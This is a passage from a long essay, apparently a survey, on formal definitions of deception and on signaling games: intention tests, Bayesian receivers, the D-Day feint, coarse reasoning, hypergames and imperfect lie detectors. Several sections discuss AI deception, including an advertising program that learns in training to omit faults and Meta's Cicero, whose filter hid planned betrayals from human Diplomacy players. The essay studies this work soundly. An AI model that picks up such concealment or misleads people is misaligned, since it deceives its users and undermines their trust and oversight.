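All five accounts require some effect on the receiver, so none counts a failed lie as deception, though BIC and Sobel still call it a lie. Many psychologists would count it as deception. *Defining deception* (Masip, Garrido and Herrero, 2004) defines deception as a deliberate attempt, "whether successful or not", to create or maintain a belief that the communicator considers false.

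Sobel's definition, unlike the others, counts the seller's honest mistake as deception, because it has no condition on what the sender believes. The case can't arise in his own games, because his senders always know the state. BIC, Ward and Chen all exclude it because the seller believes what he says. Skyrms excludes it only because it happens once. If a seller's mistakes kept bringing in sales at the buyers' expense, Skyrms would call them deception.

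The accounts differ on silence because they use different baselines. Skyrms compares the buyer's beliefs with her prior, which silence leaves unchanged, while Sobel compares them with what she would have believed after an admission, which would have corrected her. The accounts differ on the lie about the wiring because they disagree about whose gains and losses count. A fully informed buyer would also have refused the machine, so the lie leaves her no worse off and fails Skyrms's test. For Chen and colleagues, only the seller's benefit counts, and since he lost a sale, he benefits only if her safety is one of his goals. Ward and colleagues have to assume that it is, because otherwise he would have had no reason to lie.

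Both BIC and Ward's account exclude the hoverfly because it has no beliefs and makes no decisions. As with the firefly, it is unclear whether Chen and colleagues' definition covers it. Whether the hoverfly deceives on Sobel's account depends on whether a duller pattern that evolution might have produced counts as a message the fly could have sent.

The disagreements about the seller all come from conditions on his belief, the baseline and who benefits, not from a condition on intention.

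### Accidents and blame

Those who require intention usually argue that it separates deceivers from people who mislead by accident. Masip and colleagues distinguish a witness who can't give an accurate account from one who can but won't. A witness with a contaminated memory may give a false account while doing his best to be accurate. The communication researcher Gerald Miller called this an "honest error".

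However, a condition on belief already excludes honest errors, as Chen and colleagues' definition shows. A better reason to require intention than the mistaken witness is the case of someone who knows the truth and still misleads by accident. Suppose the seller jokes that his machine runs on moonlight, and a buyer who is new to the language takes him seriously and buys it. He profits, she acts sensibly on her belief, and he doesn't share it, so he meets Chen and colleagues' three formal conditions. BIC and Ward's account exclude him because he wasn't trying to convince her or to make her buy.

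Intention also matters for blame. Masip and colleagues point out that a witness who gives false testimony faces charges only if he did it deliberately. He can be charged even if he fails to deceive anyone, because the offence lies in endangering the proceedings, not in actual damage. If blame is the reason for requiring intention, it is also a reason to drop the requirement that deception succeed, which all five accounts keep.

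Intention also matters where nobody is to blame, because knowing what someone is trying to achieve helps to predict what he will do when one method fails. The mistaken seller will withdraw his claim when he is shown the broken gearbox, and the joker will apologise. A seller who meant to deceive the buyer to get the sale will look for another story.

### The case against the requirement

The main difficulty, which Miller himself saw, is that an observer can only infer an intention, so it may be impossible to be certain whether a message is deceptive. Masip and colleagues write that often only the communicator knows. This practical objection also applies to beliefs, so it would count against most of the accounts in the table. It is a stronger objection to a rule that someone must apply to thousands of messages than to a definition.

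A stronger objection to requiring intention is that a misled buyer loses the same amount whether or not the seller meant to mislead her. A regulator who wants to protect her may not need to know what the seller intended. The Federal Trade Commission's test for deceptive advertising, for instance, concerns the effect on a reasonable consumer. Biologists have another reason to leave intention out, since otherwise they couldn't say that the hoverfly deceives birds.

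But a definition that looks only at the effect on the receiver gives strange results. The online essay *Formalizing Deception* imagines a police officer who must convict or release a suspect, and an all-knowing observer who wants her to decide correctly. Something the officer learns is deceptive if the observer would rather she decided without it. If an innocent suspect truthfully admits that he was the last person seen with the victim, his admission can count as deceptive because it makes a wrongful conviction more likely. If he invents an alibi that is more convincing than his real one and she releases him, the lie doesn't count as deceptive because she made the right decision. The essay accepts both results in order to have a definition based on whether information leads to bad decisions.

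One reader replied that "deceptive" has two senses, one for information that leads someone to a false belief and another for an act meant to provide such information. This distinction fits these examples well. Skyrms's definition avoids the first result without mentioning intention, because the suspect gains nothing from looking guilty. A condition on benefit therefore excludes some of the cases that a condition on intention would exclude, but not all of them, since the joker who sold a moonlight machine also gained.

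### If the outcome were guaranteed

Ward and colleagues' account of intention is a middle position because it identifies an intention by whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been certain anyway. Suppose the seller plays a radio that drowns out a rattling bearing. He is playing it to make the sale if he would turn it off once the sale was certain, but not if he would leave it on because he likes the song, even though he profits from the noise. An investigator can in principle find out which is true by changing the situation instead of relying on what the seller says.

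The test for intention is harder to apply when an agent is indifferent between policies. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates the test so that an outcome is intentional if guaranteeing it would make another policy equally good. The paper also gives a practical version, in which an outcome is intentional if the agent would have chosen differently had it been guaranteed. The two versions can give different results for a seller who doesn't care whether he lies. If the sale were guaranteed, the truth would serve him just as well, so under the formal version he intended the sale. But he might still say "it is sound" out of habit, in which case he didn't intend the sale under the practical version. An experimenter could break the tie by paying him a small bonus for accuracy.

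For the advertising program, the answer may also depend on whether one applies the guarantee to the finished program or during training. One could tell the finished program that a buyer has already paid and see whether it now mentions the fault. A program that can't use this information will write the same advertisement as before, no matter what led it to write that way. One could instead retrain it with a point for every advertisement, regardless of sales, and see whether it still learns to leave out faults.

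Starace and colleagues apply the idea to an algorithm's design, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. Developers' plans are easier to examine than a program's reasons, and this approach makes the developers answerable. Starace and colleagues do not excuse developers for being ignorant of their algorithm's deceptive function.

The proposal works less well as a test of deception. Ward's conditions require an intention to cause the receiver's decision, but not an intention to cause her to believe something false. Any program built to sell things therefore has the required intention, including one that lists every fault. The honest program differs from the deceptive one in whether it operates as though its claims were true, and Starace and colleagues explain this in two incompatible ways. Suppose a simpler program has no repair records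 and describes every machine as sound. According to one passage, a deceptive algorithm would behave differently if the claim were true. This program would behave the same way, so it is not deceptive. But according to another passage, promoting a claim without encoding it as true is deception, which makes the program deceptive.

Their own example, Cicero, shows another problem. Cicero is a Meta program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances. Its developers trained its dialogue on truthful messages and wanted it to be largely honest. But when it planned to attack a partner, a filter rejected messages that would have revealed the plan. It played 40 games against 82 people, who were not told that one player was a program. Starace and colleagues call Cicero deceptive because of what it led those people to accept, but also say that its developers neither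 aimed at deception nor expected it. If nobody expected the deception, it can hardly be the reason for Cicero's architecture.

Arguably, the filter's job was to hide hostile plans, whatever the developers called it. But no component exists to produce a deceptive habit that a model picks up in training, so this argument does not cover such habits, which Starace and colleagues regard as a serious danger. Design-level intent therefore suits programs that people build to deceive and is least useful for programs that learn to deceive in training.

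For learned habits, retraining the program with the outcome guaranteed seems the better test. If it no longer learns to omit faults when every advertisement earns a point, whether or not it mentions faults, the extra sales explain why it learned to omit them. This is very close to what Artiga and Paternotte mean by the function of a behaviour, so for learned habits an intention differs little from a function.

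### How people judge lies

Coleman and Kay, whose experiment Sobel cites, showed their eight stories to 71 people. *Indonesians do not believe in lying* (Adha, 2020) gives adapted versions of them. In one, a guest praises a dismal party to be polite, without expecting his hostess to believe him. In another, a woman's boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex this week. She replies that the ex has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she met the ex the night before.

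Respondents were more likely to call a statement a lie the more of the three features it had. Masip and colleagues report that the intention to deceive mattered less than the speaker's disbelief but more than actual falsity. Coleman and Kay concluded that "lie" has a typical example rather than a strict definition. Turri and Turri explain that, on this view, a statement counts as a lie if it is similar enough to the typical example, and no single feature is necessary.

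Adha gave the stories to 120 Indonesian speakers and found that actual falsity mattered more than belief. He excluded 18 people who gave the "wrong" answer to the story with all three features or the story with none, a rule he took from Coleman and Kay. The rule screens out careless readers, but it also helps ensure that those two stories land at opposite ends of the scale. That was one of the results Coleman and Kay took as confirming their theory, according to hellog (2016), a blog on the history of English that quotes their summary.

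These studies are about the word "lie", so they give only indirect evidence about deception. People may well deny that the woman lied about her ex and still say that she deceived her boyfriend.

### How experimenters identify deceptive intentions

In *Who's the deceiver?*, Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024) studied intentions directly in an online experiment with 593 senders and 593 receivers. Each sender knew which of two options paid the receiver more, and that the other paid the sender more. The sender told the receiver that one of the options would pay the receiver more, and the receiver then chose between them, knowing nothing else about the payments. Senders lied 35 per cent of the time when a lie could gain them 5 pence and cost the receiver 50 pence. They lied about half the time when both amounts were 5 pence, and 60 per cent of the time when both were 50 pence.

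A true message can be an attempt to deceive if the sender expects the receiver to disbelieve it. Earlier researchers therefore asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose. But a sender who wants to hide a selfish motive can lie about this expectation too. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues added another game with the same payments, in which the message itself determined the option and the receiver only watched. Sending a false message in that game was simply a way to choose the better payment.

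| Message in the main game | Senders | Sent a false message in the other game | Deceivers by the older method | Deceivers by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, expecting trust | 233 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| True, expecting distrust | 68 | 41 | 68 | 41 |
| False, expecting trust | 223 | 187 | 223 | 223 |
| False, expecting distrust | 69 | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| All senders | 593 | 335 | 291 (49.1%) | 371 (about 62.5%) |

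The new method no longer classifies as deceptive 27 truthful senders who expected distrust but also told the truth in the other game. They seem to have been honest people who didn't expect others to trust them. It also reclassifies as deceptive 51 people who had apparently lied in the hope of being disbelieved, which would have helped the receiver. They lied again when a lie was certain to pay, so their stated expectation was probably an excuse.

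The 56 truthful senders in the top row are harder to classify as deceivers. They may have hoped the receiver would distrust them and concealed that hope, as Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues think, but some may have been willing to take the money and unwilling to trick someone into handing it over. If they are excluded, the share of deceivers falls to 53 per cent. Most such tricks would also have failed, since about 87 per cent of receivers followed the message.

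The experiment also defines a deceptive intention in its own way, as the aim of leading the receiver to a worse outcome. The seller who lied about the wiring did not have this aim. The other game does not carry out Ward's test either, because the sender's payment still depends on the message. A game that did would guarantee the option that pays the sender more, whatever message the sender chose, and offer a small bonus for telling the truth. Senders who had lied only to influence the choice would then stop lying.

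### What evidence can decide

Experiments could test some of this dispute. To find out whether ordinary speakers think that deceiving requires an intention, researchers could rerun the eight stories with "deceive" in place of "lie" and add the moonlight joke and the hoverfly. They could also check whether a program that passes the guarantee test is more likely than other programs to find a new way to mislead people when its developers block the old one. If it isn't, the predictive argument for attributing intentions to programs fails.

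Experiments cannot decide what purpose the word "deception" should serve. A court that punishes people needs to know what they intended, but a regulator can order a seller to correct an advertisement because of its effects. A biologist wants to know why the hoverfly has stripes. The developers of the advertising program have to change its training whether or not they call its omissions deception, so they need to know which rewards produced them.

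## Whether a receiver who reasons correctly can be deceived

The main formal accounts differ on intention, but all require deception to have some effect on the receiver. Some theorists doubt that anyone can have this effect on a receiver who understands the game and applies Bayes' rule.

### The averaging argument

In equilibrium, the buyer doesn't know what the seller has seen, but she knows what he would say in each case. Her posteriors, weighted by how often each message occurs, must therefore average to her prior:

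$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{sound}\mid m) = \sum_m P(\text{sound and } m) = P(\text{sound})$$

When the seller's inspector passes every sound machine and 3/7 of the faulty ones, the buyer hears "sound" 60 per cent of the time and "faulty" 40 per cent of the time. Her probability that the machine is sound rises to 0.5 after "sound" and falls to 0 after "faulty". The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as her estimate before the report. No other policy could make her overestimate his machines on average, because if one message raises her estimate, another must lower it.

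The argument also holds for the faulty machines alone. The buyer starts by giving "faulty" a probability of 0.7. Out of every seven faulty machines, three get a false certificate, which lowers that probability to 0.5, and four get an honest report, which raises it to 1. Her probability across the seven averages about 0.79, so even the owners of faulty machines bring her closer to the truth on average. The same is true of any state and any strategy that the receiver knows.

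When the sender's and receiver's interests are completely opposed, there is even less scope for deception in equilibrium, because cheap talk then conveys no information. Yet Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, observes that deception is common and succeeds even between enemies.

### Signals that receivers have learned to discount

The averaging argument has an odd consequence in the firefly example. The male started with a probability of 1/3 for a mate and 1/6 for a predator, and the first predator to copy the mating flash misled him completely. Many generations later, all the predators flash and the males have adjusted, so a male who sees a flash gives a probability of 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator. If the flash came from a predator, it has doubled the probability he gives to the truth, and his new beliefs are more accurate under both the logarithmic and the Brier rule.

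Fallis and Lewis accepted this result in 2019, before changing their account. They agreed that the flash seems deceptive but replied that not all sneaky behaviour is deception. Skyrms's definition does not exclude the flash, because the flash also raises the probability that a mate is present when there is none. In *Moral Mazes*, Robert Jackall's study of corporate managers, an executive defends his own trade in the same way, asking whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows that he and his colleagues are lying.

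### Sobel's reply

Sobel answers that each message has to be judged separately rather than on average. The buyer who gets a false certificate has the correct odds for certificates in general, but the certificate has lowered her probability that this machine is faulty from 0.7 to 0.5, when an honest report would have raised it to 1.

Under Sobel's definition, whether a sender deceives depends on whether it had a more accurate message available, not on whether the receiver has learned to discount the one it sent. The seller had a more accurate message, because the buyer would have believed the word "faulty". The predator had none, because if it stayed dark, the male would conclude that nothing was there. The definition therefore gives the same result as Fallis and Lewis's earlier analysis of the adjusted fireflies.

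A defender of the averaging argument could reply that the buyer took a gamble at fair odds and so has no complaint if she loses. This is true of the policy as a whole, since she knew it and was free to ignore the certificates. But a gambler normally bets on dice that nobody has seen, whereas the inspector knows the result of the inspection and sometimes misreports it.

Her caution also limits how often this can happen. To keep her posterior at 0.5, the seller needs a true certificate for every false one. If she bought only when her posterior was at least 0.9, he could sell at most 33 machines in 100, and about three of them would be faulty, whereas a credulous buyer would take all 70 faulty machines.

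"Reasoning correctly" can mean only updating properly given one's beliefs about the game, or it can also require those beliefs to be true. A receiver who meets both conditions can be deceived only in Sobel's sense, which judges deception case by case. Several theories of deception assume that the receiver updates properly but allow the receiver's beliefs about the game to be false.

### Literal-minded and sophisticated players

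Crawford's 2003 theory is about receivers who misjudge how the sender thinks. Some players start from the literal meaning of a message and reason only a step or two beyond it. The simplest receivers believe what they hear, while warier ones expect a lie and do the opposite of what the message suggests. Sophisticated players know the mix of players they might face and respond to it optimally.

Crawford's main example is D-Day. In 1944 the Allies could land at Calais or in Normandy, and Calais was the better target if undefended. They set up a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans concentrated on defending Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford asks why the Germans trusted a message that their enemy could easily fake. He also asks why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't feint at Normandy and take Calais.

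Suppose that landing at an undefended Calais is worth 6 to the Allies, landing at an undefended Normandy is worth 5, and landing at a defended site is worth nothing, and that the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. These payoffs and the shares in the table are invented.

| Commander | Share of that side | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Ally who expects belief | 40% | Signals Normandy, attacks Calais |
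| Ally who expects disbelief | 40% | Signals Calais, attacks Calais |
| Sophisticated Ally | 20% | Signals Calais, attacks Normandy |
| German who believes | 50% | Defends the place signalled |
| German who inverts | 30% | Defends the other place |
| Sophisticated German | 20% | Always defends Calais |

The less sophisticated Allies all expect their message to work, so they attack Calais, the more valuable target. A sophisticated German who sees a signal for Calais therefore knows that the attack will come there two times in three. He loses an average of 5 × 1/3, or about 1.7, if he defends Calais, and 6 × 2/3, or 4, if he defends Normandy. After a signal for Normandy, the attack always comes at Calais.

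The sophisticated Ally's plan draws both the believers and the sophisticated Germans to Calais, and earns 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Feinting at Normandy and attacking Calais would fool only the believers and earn 0.5 × 6 = 3. Telling the truth would earn even less, so neither sophisticated side has a reason to change. This answers both of Crawford's questions. He says sophisticated senders never try for the better prize in a sensible equilibrium, but in this example that is true only while Calais is worth less than 7.

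The trick defeats the sophisticated Germans without giving them false beliefs. They put the chance of a landing in Normandy at 20 per cent before any signal, and the signal for Calais raises it to 33 per cent. They knowingly take a good bet that sometimes loses. Averaged over all encounters, they lose 1 and the believers lose 3.4. Crawford puts "deceived" in quotation marks when he writes about sophisticated receivers.

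The plan works only while sophisticated senders are fairly rare. If they made up more than three-eighths of the Allies in this example, and the rest were still evenly divided, the sophisticated Germans would respond to a signal for Calais by defending Normandy. Crawford finds that when sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, the outcome is the same as if nobody could send messages.

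True messages can also deceive in this model. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lights campfires on the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is ambushed.

Crawford applies the same idea to exaggeration, using an experiment that Wang, Spezio and Camerer published in 2010. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose one. The receiver wanted to choose the true number, while the sender wanted the receiver to choose the true number plus 0, 1 or 2, depending on the version of the game. When the gap was 2, in equilibrium receivers would ignore the report and choose 3. In the experiment, senders exaggerated, but less than they would in any equilibrium, and receivers trusted the reports more than was good for them.

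Suppose that the true number is 2 and the sender wants the receiver to choose 3. A sender who expects to be believed reports 3. A receiver who expects this subtracts 1 and gets the right answer. A sender who thinks one step further reports 4, and the same receiver subtracts 1 and chooses 3, as the sender wanted. She reasons validly, but she assumes a less cunning sender than the one she faces. The theory does not specify the share of each type, though, and this must be estimated from the data, so the theory can fit many patterns after the fact.

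### Receivers who know only averages

A receiver can also know how often senders lie but be wrong about when they do. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) assumes that players have correct but coarse knowledge of each other's strategies and adopt the simplest theory that fits that knowledge.

Suppose a buyer hears a dealer's reports on 20 machines, one at a time. Each machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty. After each report, she states the probability that the machine is sound, then finds out whether the dealer told the truth. A fifth of dealers always tell the truth. The others want her to be wrong, and she knows that they lie half the time overall. For each machine, a dishonest dealer gains the square of her error multiplied by the machine's weight, which is five times as large for the fifth machine as for any other.

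The coarse buyer assumes that dishonest dealers lie half the time about every machine, as if by tossing a coin. After each true report, Bayes' rule then makes her more confident that this dealer is honest:

| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that he is dishonest | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Probability that this report is false | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

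A dishonest dealer can exploit this by telling the truth four times and lying about the fifth machine. The true reports earn him 0.16 + 0.11 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.36 and the lie earns 5 × 0.9² = 4.05, for a total of 4.41. If he lied about the first machine instead, he would earn 0.36 from it. The buyer would then know he was dishonest and settle on 0.5 for every later machine, so he would earn 0.25 from each of the next three and 1.25 from the fifth, for a total of 2.36.

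If a buyer knew that every dishonest dealer planned to report truthfully on four machines and lie about the fifth, the four true reports would give her no evidence of the dealer's honesty. She would put the chance of a lie about the fifth machine at 0.8, and the plan would fail. In the ordinary equilibrium, dishonest dealers therefore use this plan only about 14 per cent of the time, and it pays no better than lying earlier.

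Ettinger and Jehiel compare the coarse buyer's mistake to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their situation. The buyer takes four true reports as a sign of honesty, although a dishonest dealer also has good reason to tell the truth about cheap machines. Ettinger and Jehiel borrow a real case from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, in which a waiter named Vincent would win a large party's trust by steering the first diner to a cheaper starter, then recommend the most expensive wine.

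### Players with different pictures of the game

Unlike Ettinger and Jehiel's buyer, who knows what a dealer can do, players in a hypergame may disagree about what each of them can do. Peter Bennett, who worked in operational research, introduced the term in 1977 for conflicts in which each side sees a different game, with different options, payoffs or even players. Each side does what is best in the game it sees.

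Suppose that an independent inspector certifies all sound machines and no faulty ones. In the game as the buyer understands it, a certificate proves that a machine is sound, so her best strategy is to buy only certified machines. But the seller can also forge certificates, and he knows that she hasn't thought of this. With only honest certificates, he would sell 30 machines in 100. With forged ones he sells all 100, including 70 faulty ones. If she knew he could forge certificates, seeing one would leave her probability that the machine is sound at 0.3. She would then buy nothing, and he would lose even his honest sales.

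The buyer's observations may make her suspect the seller if they are unlikely under her picture of the game. She thinks that only 30 per cent of machines earn a certificate, so the chance that the first five she sees all have one is about 1 in 400. A seller who forged certificates for only one faulty machine in seven would raise the proportion to 40 per cent, which is much harder to notice. The hypergame doesn't determine what she does when something surprises her, so the modeller has to add a theory of how people revise their picture of a game.

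In Crawford's model of D-Day, the Germans know that the army in the estuary may be fake, while in a hypergame they could simply think that it exists. Another wartime case, which Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) use to introduce *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, fits a hypergame more closely. The Germans captured radio transmitters from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending Moscow accurate reports so that it would trust a false one later. In an earlier version of the paper, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) add that the plan did not quite succeed. The network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, got word to Moscow that the Germans controlled the transmitters, which in effect revealed to Moscow the game the Germans were playing.

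### The repeated game in the laboratory

Ettinger and Jehiel tested their theory on 417 people in Paris, mostly students, using the dealer's game with the numbers 0 and 1 in place of machines. In each of the ten standard sessions, ten receivers faced eight human senders and two computers that always told the truth. The pairs changed after each 20-period game, and everyone played five games. Human senders chose when to lie, but each had to send between 9 and 11 false messages. Receivers knew the average rate of lying but not what the human senders stood to gain.

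The table shows how often human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the key period. The coarse model assumes that a quarter of players on each side are rational and the rest reason coarsely.

| Sessions | Equilibrium | Coarse model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 27% | 28% |
| Half as many truthful computers | 7.5% | 27% | 25% |
| Key period counts ten times as much | 18% | 27% | 19% |
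| Receivers know the senders' payoffs | 14% | 27% | 19% |
| Game ends after the key period | 14% | 27% | 5% |

In the standard sessions, these deceivers outnumbered the truthful computers, which can't happen in equilibrium because receivers would stop trusting anyone in the key period. Deceivers also earned 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier, though in equilibrium both groups would earn the same.

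The match of 27 and 28 per cent does not support the coarse model, because Ettinger and Jehiel chose the share of rational players to produce it. The receivers' behaviour is better evidence. Among those who had heard four true messages, 57 per cent trusted the sender at least as much in the key period as before, as the model predicts for coarse receivers. Another 24 per cent suddenly became warier, which is close to the quarter that the model treats as rational. The trusting group earned 615 points on average and the wary group 695. Anyone could have secured 675 by ignoring every message and always choosing 0.5, so the trusting receivers did worse by listening. On average, a receiver who understood the game correctly would do at least as well by listening as by ignoring the messages.

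The third row of the table is less favourable than Ettinger and Jehiel suggest, since 19 per cent is much nearer to the equilibrium figure than to theirs. But the share fell when the key period mattered more, whereas equilibrium predicts a rise. According to the 2016 version, deceivers in those sessions also earned 675 points, compared with 403 for other senders. As Ettinger and Jehiel admit, neither theory explains the shortest game, in which senders behaved much as if they were tossing a coin each time.

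The 2016 version also considers a theory like Crawford's, but without sophisticated players. This theory correctly predicts that some senders save their lie for the key period and some receivers fall for it. It also predicts that other senders stay truthful through the key period because they expect suspicion, and that other receivers trust completely four times and then put the chance of a lie at 0.8. The experiment found almost no such senders and no such receivers. This is evidence against explaining behavior in this game by steps of reasoning, but it does not test Crawford's mixture of types.

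The fourth row of the table is relevant to hypergames, although the experiment was not about them. If receivers fell for the trick because they didn't know what senders wanted, telling them should have protected them at once. But in the first two games, deceivers still earned about 380 points, compared with less than 300 for others. From the third game on, deceiving earned no more than lying earlier. Missing information about the senders' aims is therefore not enough to explain the early successes, although having that information seems to have helped receivers learn from those early deceptions.

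### How much ignorance each account needs

The averaging argument gives a rough test of whether a receiver is wrong about the game. If she is right about it, her average estimate of the probability that something is true must equal how often it is true. The table applies this test to the worked examples. The fourth row assumes Ettinger and Jehiel's mix of senders, and the last uses the gauge that the seller secretly set 0.2 too high, which is a case of the hidden bias in Brody's model.

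| Receiver | What she or he has wrong | Estimate of | True frequency | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who knows the inspector's policy | Nothing | Sound machine | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sophisticated German | Nothing | Landing in Normandy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Believing German | How senders think | Landing in Normandy | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Coarse buyer, after four reports | When dealers lie | Honest dealer | 0.20 | 0.35 |
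| Buyer who hasn't thought of forgery | What the seller can do | Sound machine | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Buyer with the altered gauge | How the gauge behaves | Sound machine | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The sizes of the gaps depend on the figures in each example, so they can't be used to rank the theories. A gap can also be small even when individual errors are large. The altered gauge raises the average estimate by only 0.04, but a single reading on a faulty machine could raise the buyer's estimate from 0.03 to 0.84.

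In Brody's model and in the forgery case, the receiver updates perfectly and is deceived only because she does not know that the bias or the printer exists. Such models explain how someone can mislead a careful person, but they are of little use for understanding a public that already expects manipulation. Brody's informed voters removed most of the bias once they knew its statistical pattern, and a buyer who learned about the printer would stop trusting certificates.

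The coarse buyer already knows how often dealers lie and which machine matters most, so to avoid being deceived she only has to ask when a dishonest dealer would choose to lie. Experience can prompt that question. In the last two games of the standard sessions, 30 per cent of receivers who had already met a deceiver grew wary in the key period, compared with 3 per cent of those who had not. Ettinger and Jehiel still expect this kind of deception to last, because newcomers who know only the general statistics keep replacing experienced people.

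## Whether deception can be detected in general

A buyer who can't tell from a seller's incentives whether the seller is lying may have other evidence. The seller's voice may shake, or a program may flag the advertisement as suspicious. Such evidence is rarely conclusive, so its value depends on how often it is wrong and on how sellers respond to it.

### A detector that makes mistakes

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector to the sender–receiver game. The detector may be software or the sender's own tendency to give himself away. It raises an alarm with probability β when the message is false (the true-positive rate) and α when the message is true (the false-positive rate). If the two rates are equal, the alarm gives no information about whether the message is true, and the game is ordinary cheap talk.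 If β is 1 and α is 0, the detector catches every lie and raises no false alarms.

Suppose every seller says "sound", and the buyer has a detector with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3. Her prior is 0.3, as before. If she hears an alarm, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{“sound”, alarm}) = \frac{0.3\times 0.3}{0.3\times 0.3 + 0.9\times 0.7} = \frac{0.09}{0.72} = 0.125$$

and she refuses to buy. If there is no alarm, the same calculation with 0.7 in place of α and 0.1 in place of β gives 0.21/0.28, or 0.75, and she buys.

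Out of 100 machines, she now buys 21 sound ones and 7 faulty ones. Without the detector there were no sales, so even a detector that wrongly accuses three honest sellers in ten leaves both sides better off. Owners of faulty machines still lie, because one lie in ten goes undetected and they would never make a sale by admitting the fault.

If 90 per cent of machines were sound, the same alarm would lower her probability that this one is sound only to 0.75, and she would still buy. When every seller says "sound", this detector's alarm affects her decision only if her prior is between 0.125 and 0.75.

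Pawlick and colleagues analyse a more hostile sender, who wants the receiver to be wrong whatever the state. In their example, the defender of a computer network wants intruders to attack decoys, called honeypots, instead of the real systems. Real systems normally look busy and decoys look quiet. The defender can run a program that makes a real system look quiet or a decoy look busy, but an intruder may notice the program.

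This game has no "separating" equilibrium, in which each state has its own message, because an intruder would then know exactly what to attack. In a "pooling" equilibrium, the defender makes every computer look the same. In a "partially separating" one, the defender randomises, so appearances still carry some information. With the error rates above and the payoffs in the example, the share of decoys determines which occurs:

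| Share of decoys | Defender | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Makes everything look busy, or everything quiet | Attacks everything |
| 9–19% | Makes everything look busy | Attacks everything |
| 19–67% | Randomises | Trusts appearances unless there is an alarm |
| 67–83% | Makes everything look quiet | Attacks nothing |
| Above 83% | Makes everything look busy, or everything quiet | Attacks nothing |

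If 28 per cent of the computers are decoys, the defender leaves a decoy looking quiet 47 per cent of the time and disguises a real system 9 per cent of the time. These figures come from the formula that follows from the proof of the paper's theorem, not the one printed in the theorem itself. After an alarm, the intruder disbelieves a computer's appearance five times in six. He therefore judges three computers in four correctly, whatever the defender does.

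### When a better detector changes the sender's behaviour

A more accurate detector widens the middle range, in which the intruder acts on the evidence and the defender can no longer treat all computers alike. How often messages are true also depends on the balance between the detector's two kinds of error. Pawlick and colleagues prove that when both kinds of wrong guess are equally bad for the receiver and the equilibrium is unique, at least half of all messages are true if β is greater than 1 − α, and at most half are true if it is smaller. In the middle range, a detector with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3 leads to true messages 75 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for one with β = 0.7 and α = 0.1.

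The first detector encourages honesty, but partly because the sender hopes a false alarm will make the receiver disbelieve the truth. The receiver learns no more as a result, because he can reverse messages that he knows are usually false. According to the formulas, he guesses right 75 per cent of the time with either detector. He guesses right 80 per cent of the time with a detector that misses 20 per cent of lies and wrongly accuses 20 per cent of honest senders. Pawlick and colleagues recommend such balanced detectors on the basis of numerical experiments.

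A better detector can help the deceiver. Suppose 10 per cent of a defender's computers are decoys. An intruder with a poor detector ignores it and attacks every computer. With a better detector, he acts on its alarms and sometimes avoids a real system by mistake. The defender gains more from these mistakes than it loses from the decoys attracting fewer attacks.

In all these results, both players know the detector's error rates and neither can change them. The sender can change what he says in response to the detector, but he can't lower its accuracy, for example by practising keeping his voice steady.

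### Deceivable and undeceivable regions

When lying is costly, the buyer can correct for exaggeration without a detector, except near the top of the scale. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, study where this correction fails in the earlier game about the size of an order. In an "undeceivable region", each quality leads to a different claim, so the buyer can work back from the claim to the truth. In a "deceivable region", sellers with different qualities make the same claim, so the buyer knows only that the quality lies in that region.

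With $b$ for the conflict of interest and $k$ for the cost of lying, as before, the seller's claims reach the highest one available at the cut-off quality

$$\hat\theta = 1 - \frac{b}{k}\left(1 - e^{-k/b}\right)$$

| Conflict of interest $b$ | Cost of lying $k$ | Cut-off $\hat\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of $k$ to $b$, so doubling the cost of lying has the same effect as halving the conflict of interest. The true boundary is often lower than the cut-off, because sellers just below the cut-off may also prefer to make the highest claim. In the second row, the boundary is about 0.76. A seller with quality 0.78 could still distinguish himself, but by exaggerating slightly more he can make the highest claim and get an order of about 0.88, which is exactly what he wants.

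As in Kartik's analysis, the buyer can never tell some of the best machines apart, but "deceivable" is a strong word for her position, because she knows how little she can learn from the message and her orders are right on average. The highest claim doesn't deceive her by Sobel's definition either, since any other claim in use would have convinced her of a false quality.

The buyer can also investigate. In one of Zhang and Zhu's examples, the penalty for lying is so small that the whole range is deceivable, and the buyer can learn from the messages only whether the quality is above or below 0.25. She then runs a test that identifies, with 90% accuracy, which half of the remaining range the quality is in. This cuts her average loss from about 0.04 to 0.02.

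### The simplicity bubble

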